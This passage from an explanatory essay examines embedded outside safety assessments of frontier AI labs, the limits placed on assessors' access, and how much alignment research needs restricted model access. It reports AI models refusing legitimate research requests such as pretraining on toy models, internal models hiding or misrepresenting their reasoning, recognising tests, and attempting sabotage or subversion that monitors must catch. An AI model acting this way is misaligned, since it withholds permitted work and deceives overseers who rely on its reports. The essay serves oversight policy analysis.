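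The right is valuable, but it can't replace missing evidence. Suppose Apollo reported that OpenAI's monitors caught 60 of 100 sabotage attempts, and OpenAI removed the description of the attempts. Readers would know the score and that something was missing, but not whether the attempts were realistic, so they couldn't tell whether 60% was reassuring.

Transluce has editorial control over its report, with two restrictions. OpenAI can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about OpenAI's unreleased models, although Transluce staff will have access to at least one. The second restriction is awkward because the risks of internal models were a large part of the case for embedding. The public report will cover only released models, which outsiders can already study to some extent.

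Transluce will give its complete findings, including any it doesn't publish, to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can act on them. Transluce can also take disputes to that committee if OpenAI's executives don't resolve them. It says the committee is independent of the company's management, but the committee is still part of OpenAI's governance. Transluce has promised to publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and outside readers will have to infer a good deal from that list.

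### The secure environment and conversations with staff

The protocols that OpenAI published with the pilots cover a secure on-site environment, disputes, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and the time between a finding and its publication. Under Transluce's terms, its staff use devices and infrastructure that OpenAI provides on site. OpenAI approves each person before the pilot starts and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Assessors can ask for more material once they are on site, and OpenAI decides whether to provide it.

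Apollo's assessors, though embedded at OpenAI, can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else at the company approaches them, they have to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people it hasn't approved.

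A separate rule governs how they can use what they hear. If an engineer mentions over lunch that a monitor was switched off for two days in August, for example, Apollo can't publish this on the engineer's word. It must get a formal statement from OpenAI, called an attestation, or establish the fact independently, perhaps from the monitoring records. If OpenAI declines to make a statement, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

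Requiring confirmation is reasonable because an engineer may misremember, or may not know that another monitor was running at the time. Staff would also soon stop having lunch with an assessor who published what they said there. The approved list is harder to defend because it can steer assessors towards the staff who are most comfortable with the company's practices, even if nobody intends that. Staff with concerns have to make themselves known to the company before they can explain those concerns to an assessor.

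Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none of the four could read the company's internal Slack messages. She thinks outside researchers need these conversations because employees "tell you what you're missing".

### METR's assessment at Anthropic

Anthropic pledged employee-level access for embedded evaluators before OpenAI did. METR has since published an independent assessment of how much AI was accelerating research and development at Anthropic in October 2026. It found a significant speed-up. NPR reports that this worried people in the field because it suggested that leading companies might be getting close to AI that builds more powerful AI by itself.

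METR's assessment is evidence that a company will let outsiders publish an unsettling finding, but it isn't evidence for working on site. The title places the research being measured at Anthropic but doesn't specify where METR worked. An evaluator with an employee's account could read internal documents and interview staff from home, while a visitor in the office could have less access. Anyone who cites METR's work as proof that serious assessment has to happen in the office would need to show where METR worked and what it learned there that it couldn't have learned remotely.

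### What physical presence adds

Having assessors in its building lets a developer control their devices, supervise them, explain things easily and impose sanctions quickly. A contract with remote assessors can partly provide each of these.

| Benefit of presence | Remote substitute | What the substitute lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled devices | A company laptop that displays files held on the company's servers and stores none | Nobody can stop the user photographing the screen |
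| Supervision | Session logs, and a second person's approval before sensitive files open | Nobody can see who else is in the room |
| Informal explanation | A staff chat account, regular calls and the right to contact anyone | Chance meetings, and remarks that people won't put in writing |
| Quick sanctions | Closing the account, agreed damages, and suspending the evaluator's whole organisation | The company can't be sure of getting the device back |

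Device control is the strongest argument for a secure room. It matters most for material that is valuable in bulk and easy to photograph, such as source code or training recipes. It matters much less for a million transcripts, because photographing them at one page every five seconds would take almost two months without sleep, even if each were only a page long. Device control also protects only against people in the room, not against attackers who break in over the network. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that security reviews have found the systems of both Anthropic and OpenAI highly vulnerable to state-backed hackers.

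In-person supervision is probably less valuable than it appears. A supervisor can see an assessor pick up a phone, but can't tell an innocent question from one meant to help a competitor. Logs are more useful for spotting odd patterns, such as an assessor on one project opening files from another. The two work well together, but a company with remote assessors has only the logs.

Informal explanation is the most useful of the four benefits for the quality of the research. Internal documents are full of abbreviations and half-abandoned plans, and five minutes with the person who wrote the code can save a week of work. The experiments on trust described earlier also suggest that people who have met, or at least talked, cooperate sooner. But OpenAI's rules restrict this benefit more than the other three. An assessor in another city with a Slack account and permission to call anyone could well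 learn more about how OpenAI works than one who sits in its office and talks only to people on a list.

Working on site hardly affects how quickly an evaluator can be sanctioned, since an administrator can close an account as fast as a guard can take a badge. For a professional evaluator, the heavier penalty is losing future access at every company, which applies to remote work as well.

A sensible arrangement would therefore have assessors travel to a secure room for a few days to examine code and training recipes, and do the rest of the work remotely on company laptops. They would lose some casual contact, though a week of meetings at the start would recover part of it. Splitting the work this way would also widen the choice of assessors, since many people with families or visa problems cannot spend four months in San Francisco.

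### The dismissals of October 2026

Even OpenAI's own staff have fallen out with it over what they could share. On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team: the researchers Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to audit the incident independently.

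OpenAI said at the time that the three had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures" and had broken the trust its work depends on. It said in a 9 October statement that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies (quoted in CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) reports that the company described a pattern of misconduct but did not give specific reasons. The company also did not connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face investigation.

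The three gave a different account in a joint letter published on 8 October. They denied leaking concerns about how well OpenAI could monitor its Astra model, which The Information had reported on 1 September, and denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR. Korbak said OpenAI had told him verbally that the reason was the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and that the IT department failed to remove it when she told them she no longer needed it.

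These accounts don't flatly contradict each other. Korbak could have had full authority to talk to METR and still have told it something that OpenAI considered off limits. Wang could have had working access to an inbox and still have broken a policy by opening it. Whether either did so depends on what the policies said and what exactly passed between the people involved, and OpenAI has published neither. Employers often keep such details private for legal reasons, so its silence isn't evidence that it has no case, but nobody outside can check the claim that the policies were clear.

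Moving an audit on site does not settle what counts as a leak. Sharing is much harder to distinguish from leaking when the recipient is an auditor the company has invited than when it is a stranger on the internet, because the auditor is there to receive sensitive information. The same sentence can be a helpful answer or a breach, depending on whether it falls within the audit's scope, and the scope may change as the auditor finds new things to ask about.

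Written rules could settle some of this. A company could list the subjects its contact person may discuss, keep a shared log of what they disclose, and name someone to answer doubtful cases within a day. Contacts who recorded their disclosures would have a defence, and the company would have evidence if it found a conversation missing from the log. OpenAI's list of approved employees specifies only who may speak, but Korbak's role was to speak to METR, and the dispute was about how he did it.

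The dismissals may also have made embedded assessment harder. The letter warns that sudden, poorly explained firings are "chilling the open culture" at OpenAI, and Wang said that anyone who works closely with outside safety groups could be next. The three have an interest in this interpretation, but an employee who doesn't know why a colleague was dismissed can stay safe simply by telling assessors as little as possible. The power to punish quickly is one advantage of having people in the building, but it can weaken another, which is that explanations are easy to get.

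The letter also expressed fear that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR or to give auditors much narrower access. The first fear was mistaken, since OpenAI included METR in the November pilots. Assessors and critics soon complained about narrower access, though no public evidence links the limits to the dismissals.

### Promised access and actual access

On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". The access the company announced two months later falls short of that, because evaluators do not have Slack and may talk to only some staff. Transluce says its own access "is not comparable" to an employee's.

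Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, praises the choice of assessors and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them. But he objects to the change of standard. OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling the commitments it made in the White House agreement of 30 September, without mentioning Altman's earlier and much stronger promise. He takes this as a sign that the company is retreating from that promise, though he hopes the pilots will be a step towards keeping it. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable.

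OpenAI replies that this is a beginning. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors would have deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their importance to particular safety claims. A spokesperson told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that OpenAI expects to deepen these relationships over time. This reply has some merit. A company that opened every system to several outside organisations at once would raise *n* in the leak formula before anyone had tested the controls, and a six-week trial is a reasonable way to find faults in them. The reply would be better if OpenAI had published a date or a condition for moving to fuller access.

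The dispute sharpened in early December, less than three weeks after the announcement. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a mischaracterisation of the initial access the company had intended to give. He said he was disappointed by an "attempt to influence decision making" while discussions continued. Faisal (2026) reports both statements in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, along with a memo in which Nightingale calls the access insufficient to assess the claims Apollo is supposed to examine.

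Chen's word "initial" may explain part of the disagreement, since OpenAI had always described Apollo's work as having two stages. But the materials OpenAI listed for the first stage included monitoring systems and flagged behaviour as well as training records. It did say "selected", which could mean very little material. On the public evidence, Apollo seems to have the stronger case about what a reader of the announcement would have expected. Without the contract, it is harder to say whether OpenAI broke an agreement.

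The narrow scope matters more for some claims than for others. Apollo's third claim is that models haven't attempted subversion during internal use. One clear incident would refute it, and an assessor might find one even in a small sample, but confirming the claim takes far more evidence. If Apollo checked 3,000 randomly chosen sessions and found no attempts, it could be 95% confident that fewer than 1 session in 1,000 involved one. In a company with a million sessions, that would still allow nearly 1,000 attempts. If the sample came from one part of one model's training, it would support no conclusion about internal use. Restricted access will probably matter less for Transluce's more modest question about the quality of OpenAI's tests.

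Faisal reports that OpenAI has cited assessments like these in arguing against government-led oversight, saying that US agencies lack the expertise to evaluate frontier models. The result matters beyond the pilots because OpenAI's argument depends on assessors being able to reach a conclusion.

### Dependence on the host

An assessor inside a company depends on it for almost everything. OpenAI approves the people, provides the computers, decides on requests for more material and reviews the reports. Like remote evaluators, assessors want to be invited back, and the details of Transluce's follow-up assessment aren't final. Daily face-to-face contact with the same researchers builds trust, but it may also do as much as any contract to soften an assessor's conclusions, since people find it hard to write harshly about colleagues they like.

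Money adds to the problem in Goodfire's case. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests some independence. Still, a firm isn't well placed to audit a company that might one day buy it and whose researchers are its main readers. OpenAI would do better to describe Goodfire's work as research collaboration.

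Apollo's conduct is the best evidence against the worry about capture, because a captured assessor would have kept quiet. According to EconoTimes, Apollo had said publicly that the pilot's terms fell below its own standard for a credible embedded evaluation. It then criticised OpenAI by name while still negotiating for access. But Chen's reaction shows the risk of speaking out, and a smaller organisation with no other clients might decide not to take it.

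Several measures would reduce the assessor's dependence on the company without ending the arrangement. The assessor could choose its own staff, subject only to a security check. A funder or a public body could pay the assessor, since auditors' fees from the companies they audit are a known source of trouble in finance. A third party could settle disputes over access and redaction within a fixed time; at present, a committee of OpenAI's own foundation has the final decision. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that the findings have to influence the company's decisions about how to proceed, which a contract about access cannot ensure by itself. Otherwise, Apollo warns, embedded evaluations "may not amount to much".

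## How much alignment work these limits affect

Embedded assessors want evidence that exists only inside a company, but many alignment researchers never need it. A mathematical proof, for example, is as easy to check on a public forum as inside a company. How much of the field can do without such evidence depends on how one classifies and counts the work.

### Work sorted by the access it needs

The table sorts alignment work by the least access needed to answer the research question, which may be less than the researchers had. If an Anthropic team studies a tiny model it trained for the purpose, the work counts as open, because an outsider could do the same. Work is closed but remote if it needs restricted material that researchers can reach over a network. It is on site if whoever controls the material currently requires researchers to come in person, even if another arrangement would be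 possible.

| Type of work | Least access it needs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | None | Open |
| Interpretability on open-weight models | Downloadable weights | Open |
| Experiments on deliberately flawed small models | Downloadable weights and a modest computer | Open |
| Tests of public models | An ordinary account | Open, though fees and safeguards can get in the way |
| Pre-release evaluation | Queries to an unreleased model | Closed but remote |
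| Inspection of training runs | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records | On site in OpenAI's pilots, though much of it could be remote |
| Biological or cyber capability testing | A model with weakened safeguards, and often hazardous questions | Closed but remote, except for laboratory experiments |

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a 2025 paper by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, is an example of theoretical work that anyone who can follow the mathematics can check. It concerns debate, a proposed safety method in which two AI systems argue in front of a weaker judge. A dishonest system can hide one false step among so many that its opponent can't find it. In the paper's version, one system splits a claim into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, an honest system can then win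 with about as much computing power as a dishonest one.

EleutherAI's 2026 project on misleading hints is typical of interpretability on open-weight models. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) made deliberately flawed models by training open-weight models on harmful advice about narrow subjects such as medicine. The models then gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects too. Even a model with half a billion parameters, small enough to run on a home computer, did this.

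*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) relied on tests of public models to judge how far AI might speed up AI research. Such work is open in principle, but Charnock and colleagues point out that limits on customers' query rates may leave evaluators with too little data for a statistically significant result.

The closed projects need different things. *A Science of Scheming* reports that in April 2026 Apollo Research compared a representative final checkpoint of GPT-5.5 with earlier checkpoints and other models, and found no sign of a substantially higher risk from scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend). METR's study of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run is one of the embedded pilots. Britain's AISI ran its 122 cyberattack tests with the developers' filters switched off, but on its own simulated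 networks rather than in a developer's office. Biological experiments need a laboratory, but for reasons unrelated to secrecy.

Outsiders can still do some work on a restricted model. When few people could use Mythos Preview, Ho (2026) compiled the public evidence on its hacking ability in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* Outsiders can check the reasoning in such an article, but not the evidence that Anthropic kept private.

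### Counts of papers

The most useful count of model access in safety research is more than three years old. In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) classified 66 safety papers collected in April 2023. They started with papers published since 2020 by Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and Conjecture, then added relevant papers that cited those papers.

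| Who did the research | Own organisation's model | Model behind a public interface | Open-source model | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private firms | 26 | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| Academics | 1 | 5 | 10 | 2 |
| Firms and academics together | 4 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Independent researchers | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only 28 of the 66 papers, or 42%, relied entirely on open-source models or public interfaces. The other 58% did not necessarily all need confidential information, because the column for an organisation's own model includes anything the researchers had built themselves. It therefore includes a paper by independent researchers. The sample also started with papers from companies, so it probably overstates their share of the field.

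The kind of model access papers used varied greatly with the type of research. Of 25 interpretability papers, 14 used the organisation's own models and nine used open-source models. None relied on a public interface alone, because an interface that returns only text doesn't show what happens inside the network. Five of the six papers that used only a public interface were evaluation papers.

Bucknall and Trager also interviewed 12 researchers. Seven of them, all academics, said access often decided whether a project went ahead. One needed to fine-tune the largest models and found that even the open-source ones were too expensive and complicated to train. Eight complained that companies disclosed too little about the models they offered. Some thought plain queries were enough for many evaluations, although a PhD student said the fees added up quickly for anyone who wanted statistically significant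 results.

Outsiders have since gained better access to models. By July 2025, DeepSeek, Meta and Zhipu AI had published the weights of their frontier models, and Google and xAI had published the weights of weaker ones, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025). OpenAI let customers fine-tune models with reinforcement learning, and Anthropic gave safety researchers $1,000 or more in free queries. Anthropic had also given one outsider, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, employee-level access. But developers still decided what access outsiders got to closed models, and it was often only a public interface, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes.

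Nobody seems to have repeated the 2023 count. A small sample from 2026 gives some idea of the other end of the field. It consists of 12 publications by METR and Apollo, two evaluators with unusually good access, classified by the same rule of least access:

- Open (1): the capability update by Kinniment and colleagues.
- Closed but remote (9): Apollo's six model assessments, its July study of how reinforcement learning makes models seek reward, METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, and its *Frontier Risk Report*.
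- Closed, location unclear (2): METR's assessment of research at Anthropic, and its review of part of Anthropic's August risk report.

Some of these placements are judgement calls. Apollo's assessments count as closed because its description of the programme suggests that all six used pre-release access. They count as remote because nothing public indicates that the work had to happen in a developer's building. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff "worked at Anthropic" for 11 weeks, which could mean in its offices or just with its employees.

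The sample is also lopsided because both organisations exist largely to test frontier systems. SPAR listed 137 projects for spring 2026 alone. If only half of those needed nothing restricted, adding all 137 to the sample would raise the open share from 1 in 12 to nearly half.

Hours of work might be a better measure than papers, but few organisations publish them. Bot Mutiny puts METR's effort at Anthropic at about two and a half full-time people over 11 weeks, or roughly half a person-year. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI should take about two person-years. Both are much smaller than a remote programme with hundreds of participants, even if each participant gives only a few hours a week. Restricted work therefore looks like a small part of the field by headcount, at least outside the companies, but it seems to provide a much larger share of the evidence on frontier models.

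### Why published papers undercount restricted work

Counting published papers can understate how much alignment work needs restricted material, because researchers need someone's permission to publish that work but can publish open work whenever it is ready. Suppose a field has 100 projects, of which 60 need restricted material. If a quarter of those 60 lead to a paper and three-quarters of the other 40 do, readers will see 15 restricted papers and 30 open ones. Restricted work would then make up a third of the papers but 60% of the projects. Correcting for this would require the two publication rates, which outsiders don't know.

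Even a published paper may contain little of the work behind it, but a simple count would include it as one paper, just like an open project with all its data online. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes METR's main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, though it found some of the removals hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

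METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of that report and other non-public data. METR agreed that Anthropic's models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have passed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A reader with only the public version would have had much less evidence for either judgement.

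Evaluators don't always say what access they have, so an outsider may classify their papers wrongly. In the comments on *Model access for third parties*, a LessWrong post from mid-2026, someone at METR wrote that, as far as they knew, METR had made public statements about its access only for models it had already published evaluations of. The count also leaves out projects that never started. The academics who told Bucknall and Trager that they had switched to other subjects are presumably counted as authors of open papers, although the work they wanted to do was closed to them.

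### The gap between internal and public models

If public models were nearly as capable as internal ones, researchers could often study the public version instead. METR's report on Anthropic contains the best public data on this. It uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one score (*Epoch Capabilities Index*). Epoch's index covers 37 benchmarks, according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Anthropic's version also includes internal benchmarks, so its scores aren't comparable with Epoch's public ones (*Over eight months of progress in two*).

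In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton used METR's published chart to compare the best internal and public Claude models on each day from late February to late September 2026. The internal model was about five points ahead on average. The average lead was 5.4 points when Brinton accounted for the period when Anthropic had withdrawn Claude Fable, and 4.5 in another version of the calculation. These figures are Brinton's own calculations, not findings by METR.

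Points on such an index aren't percentages. A common way to build one is to give each AI model an ability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D*, so that the expected score is

1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))),

where *a* determines how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. If *a* is 0.1, a value chosen only for illustration, an extra five points raises a score of 50% to 62%. The effect can be greater on long tasks. A model that succeeds at each step of a ten-step task 80% of the time will complete the whole task in about 11% of attempts. Five more points would raise its success rate per step to 87%, and its rate for the whole task to about 24%.

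*dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) puts the recent trend on METR's chart at about 29 points a year, so the five-point gap is roughly nine weeks of progress. At the previous period's rate, which METR's estimates imply was about 15 points a year, five points would have taken four months.

That conversion is rough. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. At those rates, five points would equal anything from about six weeks to more than fifteen. dprkay warns that the error bars are very large. In two cases where an internal version and a public model shared a date on the chart, the difference was only 1.6 or 1.7 points, or about three weeks. These cases may involve two versions of the same underlying model, whereas Brinton's average also includes long periods when the public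 had no equivalent of Mythos.

Other evidence suggests the gap could be larger. The chart counts an internal version only once most Anthropic employees could use it, so it may miss stronger versions that a small team already had. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) reported that, in November, people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. An Anthropic mathematician had already used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The sources were anonymous and "far more powerful" is vague, but their account is more recent than Brinton's figures, which stop in September and cover only one company.

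The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects the gap to grow. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, he argues that a fixed delay will cover more progress as AI development speeds up. At 29 points a year, a three-month delay equals about seven points, and it would equal twice that if the pace doubled. Preparing a model for release also takes safeguards, legal work and product design that a company doesn't need for its own research. Delaying release for safety can also widen the gap. *Beware delaying public deployment*, written when Anthropic had kept Mythos from the public for more than four months, tentatively recommends against such delays unless the company also slows development.

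### Which findings carry over

Mathematical results hold for any model. Positive findings about a public model's capabilities usually carry over to more advanced models too. If a public model can find a certain kind of software flaw, a stronger model from the same family with fewer safeguards probably can as well. Negative findings don't carry over, because an ability missing from the public model may have appeared in the next version. One of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees gave an example from 2023, when GPT-4 could keep track of words that a user had replaced with letters such as *x* and *y*, but large open-source models struggled. Researchers wondered whether it was worth studying the inner workings of models that couldn't reliably do the task.

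Rates of misbehaviour measured on public models carry over poorly to internal ones. If a public model cheats on 4% of tasks, an internal one might cheat more because it finds more ways to do so, or less because its developer has improved the training. It might also recognise that it is being tested. Mills's sources said that the most advanced internal models had sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a misleading account of it. A monitor that works well on the written reasoning of an open-weight model could therefore fail on these models, and nobody can find out without trying it on them.

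Methods fall somewhere in between. A researcher can develop a steering vector or a lie detector on an open-weight model, and the code should run on any network with a similar design, but the researcher has to measure how well it works again on each new model. With structured access, that check may take only a few queries or one remote job, even though the method took months to develop.

Outside researchers can also draw wrong conclusions about public models because they don't know how the developers trained them. Bucknall and Trager describe a researcher who attributed a model's odd behaviour to training on human feedback and learned after publication that the model had received no such training. Researchers can check such assumptions when a model's weights, training data and training code are all public, but most open-weight releases include only the weights.

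Model safeguards also affect some researchers more than others. In the comments on *Model access for third parties*, one researcher said that protections against cyber misuse had been a huge issue for their group's work on AI control (ways to get useful work safely from a model that may be untrustworthy). Another found that Claude Fable refused requests involving pretraining, the main stage of training, even for toy models. A third had done extensive interpretability work on small networks with Fable's help and met no refusals. These are anecdotes, but they show that safeguards on the AI tools researchers use can limit open research on any topic.

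Insiders also have better AI assistants for the same work. In a forecast quoted in the post, the newest models speed up software research 84-fold in February 2029, while models three months older speed it up ninefold. According to the post, these numbers probably overstate the effect on outsiders, who often do other kinds of research. Outsiders now get new models perhaps nine weeks after insiders do, and the disadvantage is probably much smaller than in the forecast, but it affects every type of work in the table, including theory.

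### Whether the most important work needs inside access

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol gives some support to Apollo Research's argument that outside testing needs employee-equivalent access. METR was somewhat reassured because the model misbehaved openly and OpenAI noticed. If later models are seen misbehaving less, they may be safer or they may have learned to avoid the monitors. METR says that finding out which requires deep access to internal systems, which an ordinary pre-release evaluation doesn't provide.

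The case for open models is that researchers still lack reliable methods, and most methods can be developed without secrets. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that the science of losing control of AI is too immature for auditors to simply verify companies' claims. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system would try to undermine human control, and a model's good scores may only show that training taught it to pass the tests. Cotra still thinks auditors are valuable, but doesn't believe the field can develop safety standards while it depends on opaque judgements.

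METR's experience at Anthropic is good evidence for Cotra's concern. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw internal benchmark results, staffing figures and data on computing power, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR still found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to combine it. More access alone would not have removed that uncertainty. If the evidence had been public, other researchers could at least have argued about what it meant.

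The two positions mostly concern different questions. Finding out whether a particular company's models are currently under control requires inside access, not just open-weight models. Researchers can start with open models when studying how to detect deception at all, and will probably make faster progress there because thousands of people can look for flaws in the results. The exception is behaviour that appears only in the most capable models, such as convincing false reasoning. If Mills's sources are right, this exception is growing and includes some of the behaviour that matters most.

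A more radical answer is to make companies close the gap. Brinton would let them use only publicly released models for their own research. Patel proposes barring companies from using a model to build its successor until the public has had access to it for at least 90 days. He argues that a model too dangerous for the public is even more dangerous when it is building other models. That seems right if the danger is that the model might deceive its developers, but less so if the danger is misuse, since a company's staff are much less likely than millions of strangers to include someone who wants a bioweapon.

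For open researchers, 90 days with each new model would be much better than waiting for a release that may never come. They would still be studying a version with safeguards, and Patel accepts that it might refuse to help with frontier machine learning research. Unless companies made exceptions, these refusals could block some of the safety experiments the rule was meant to allow.
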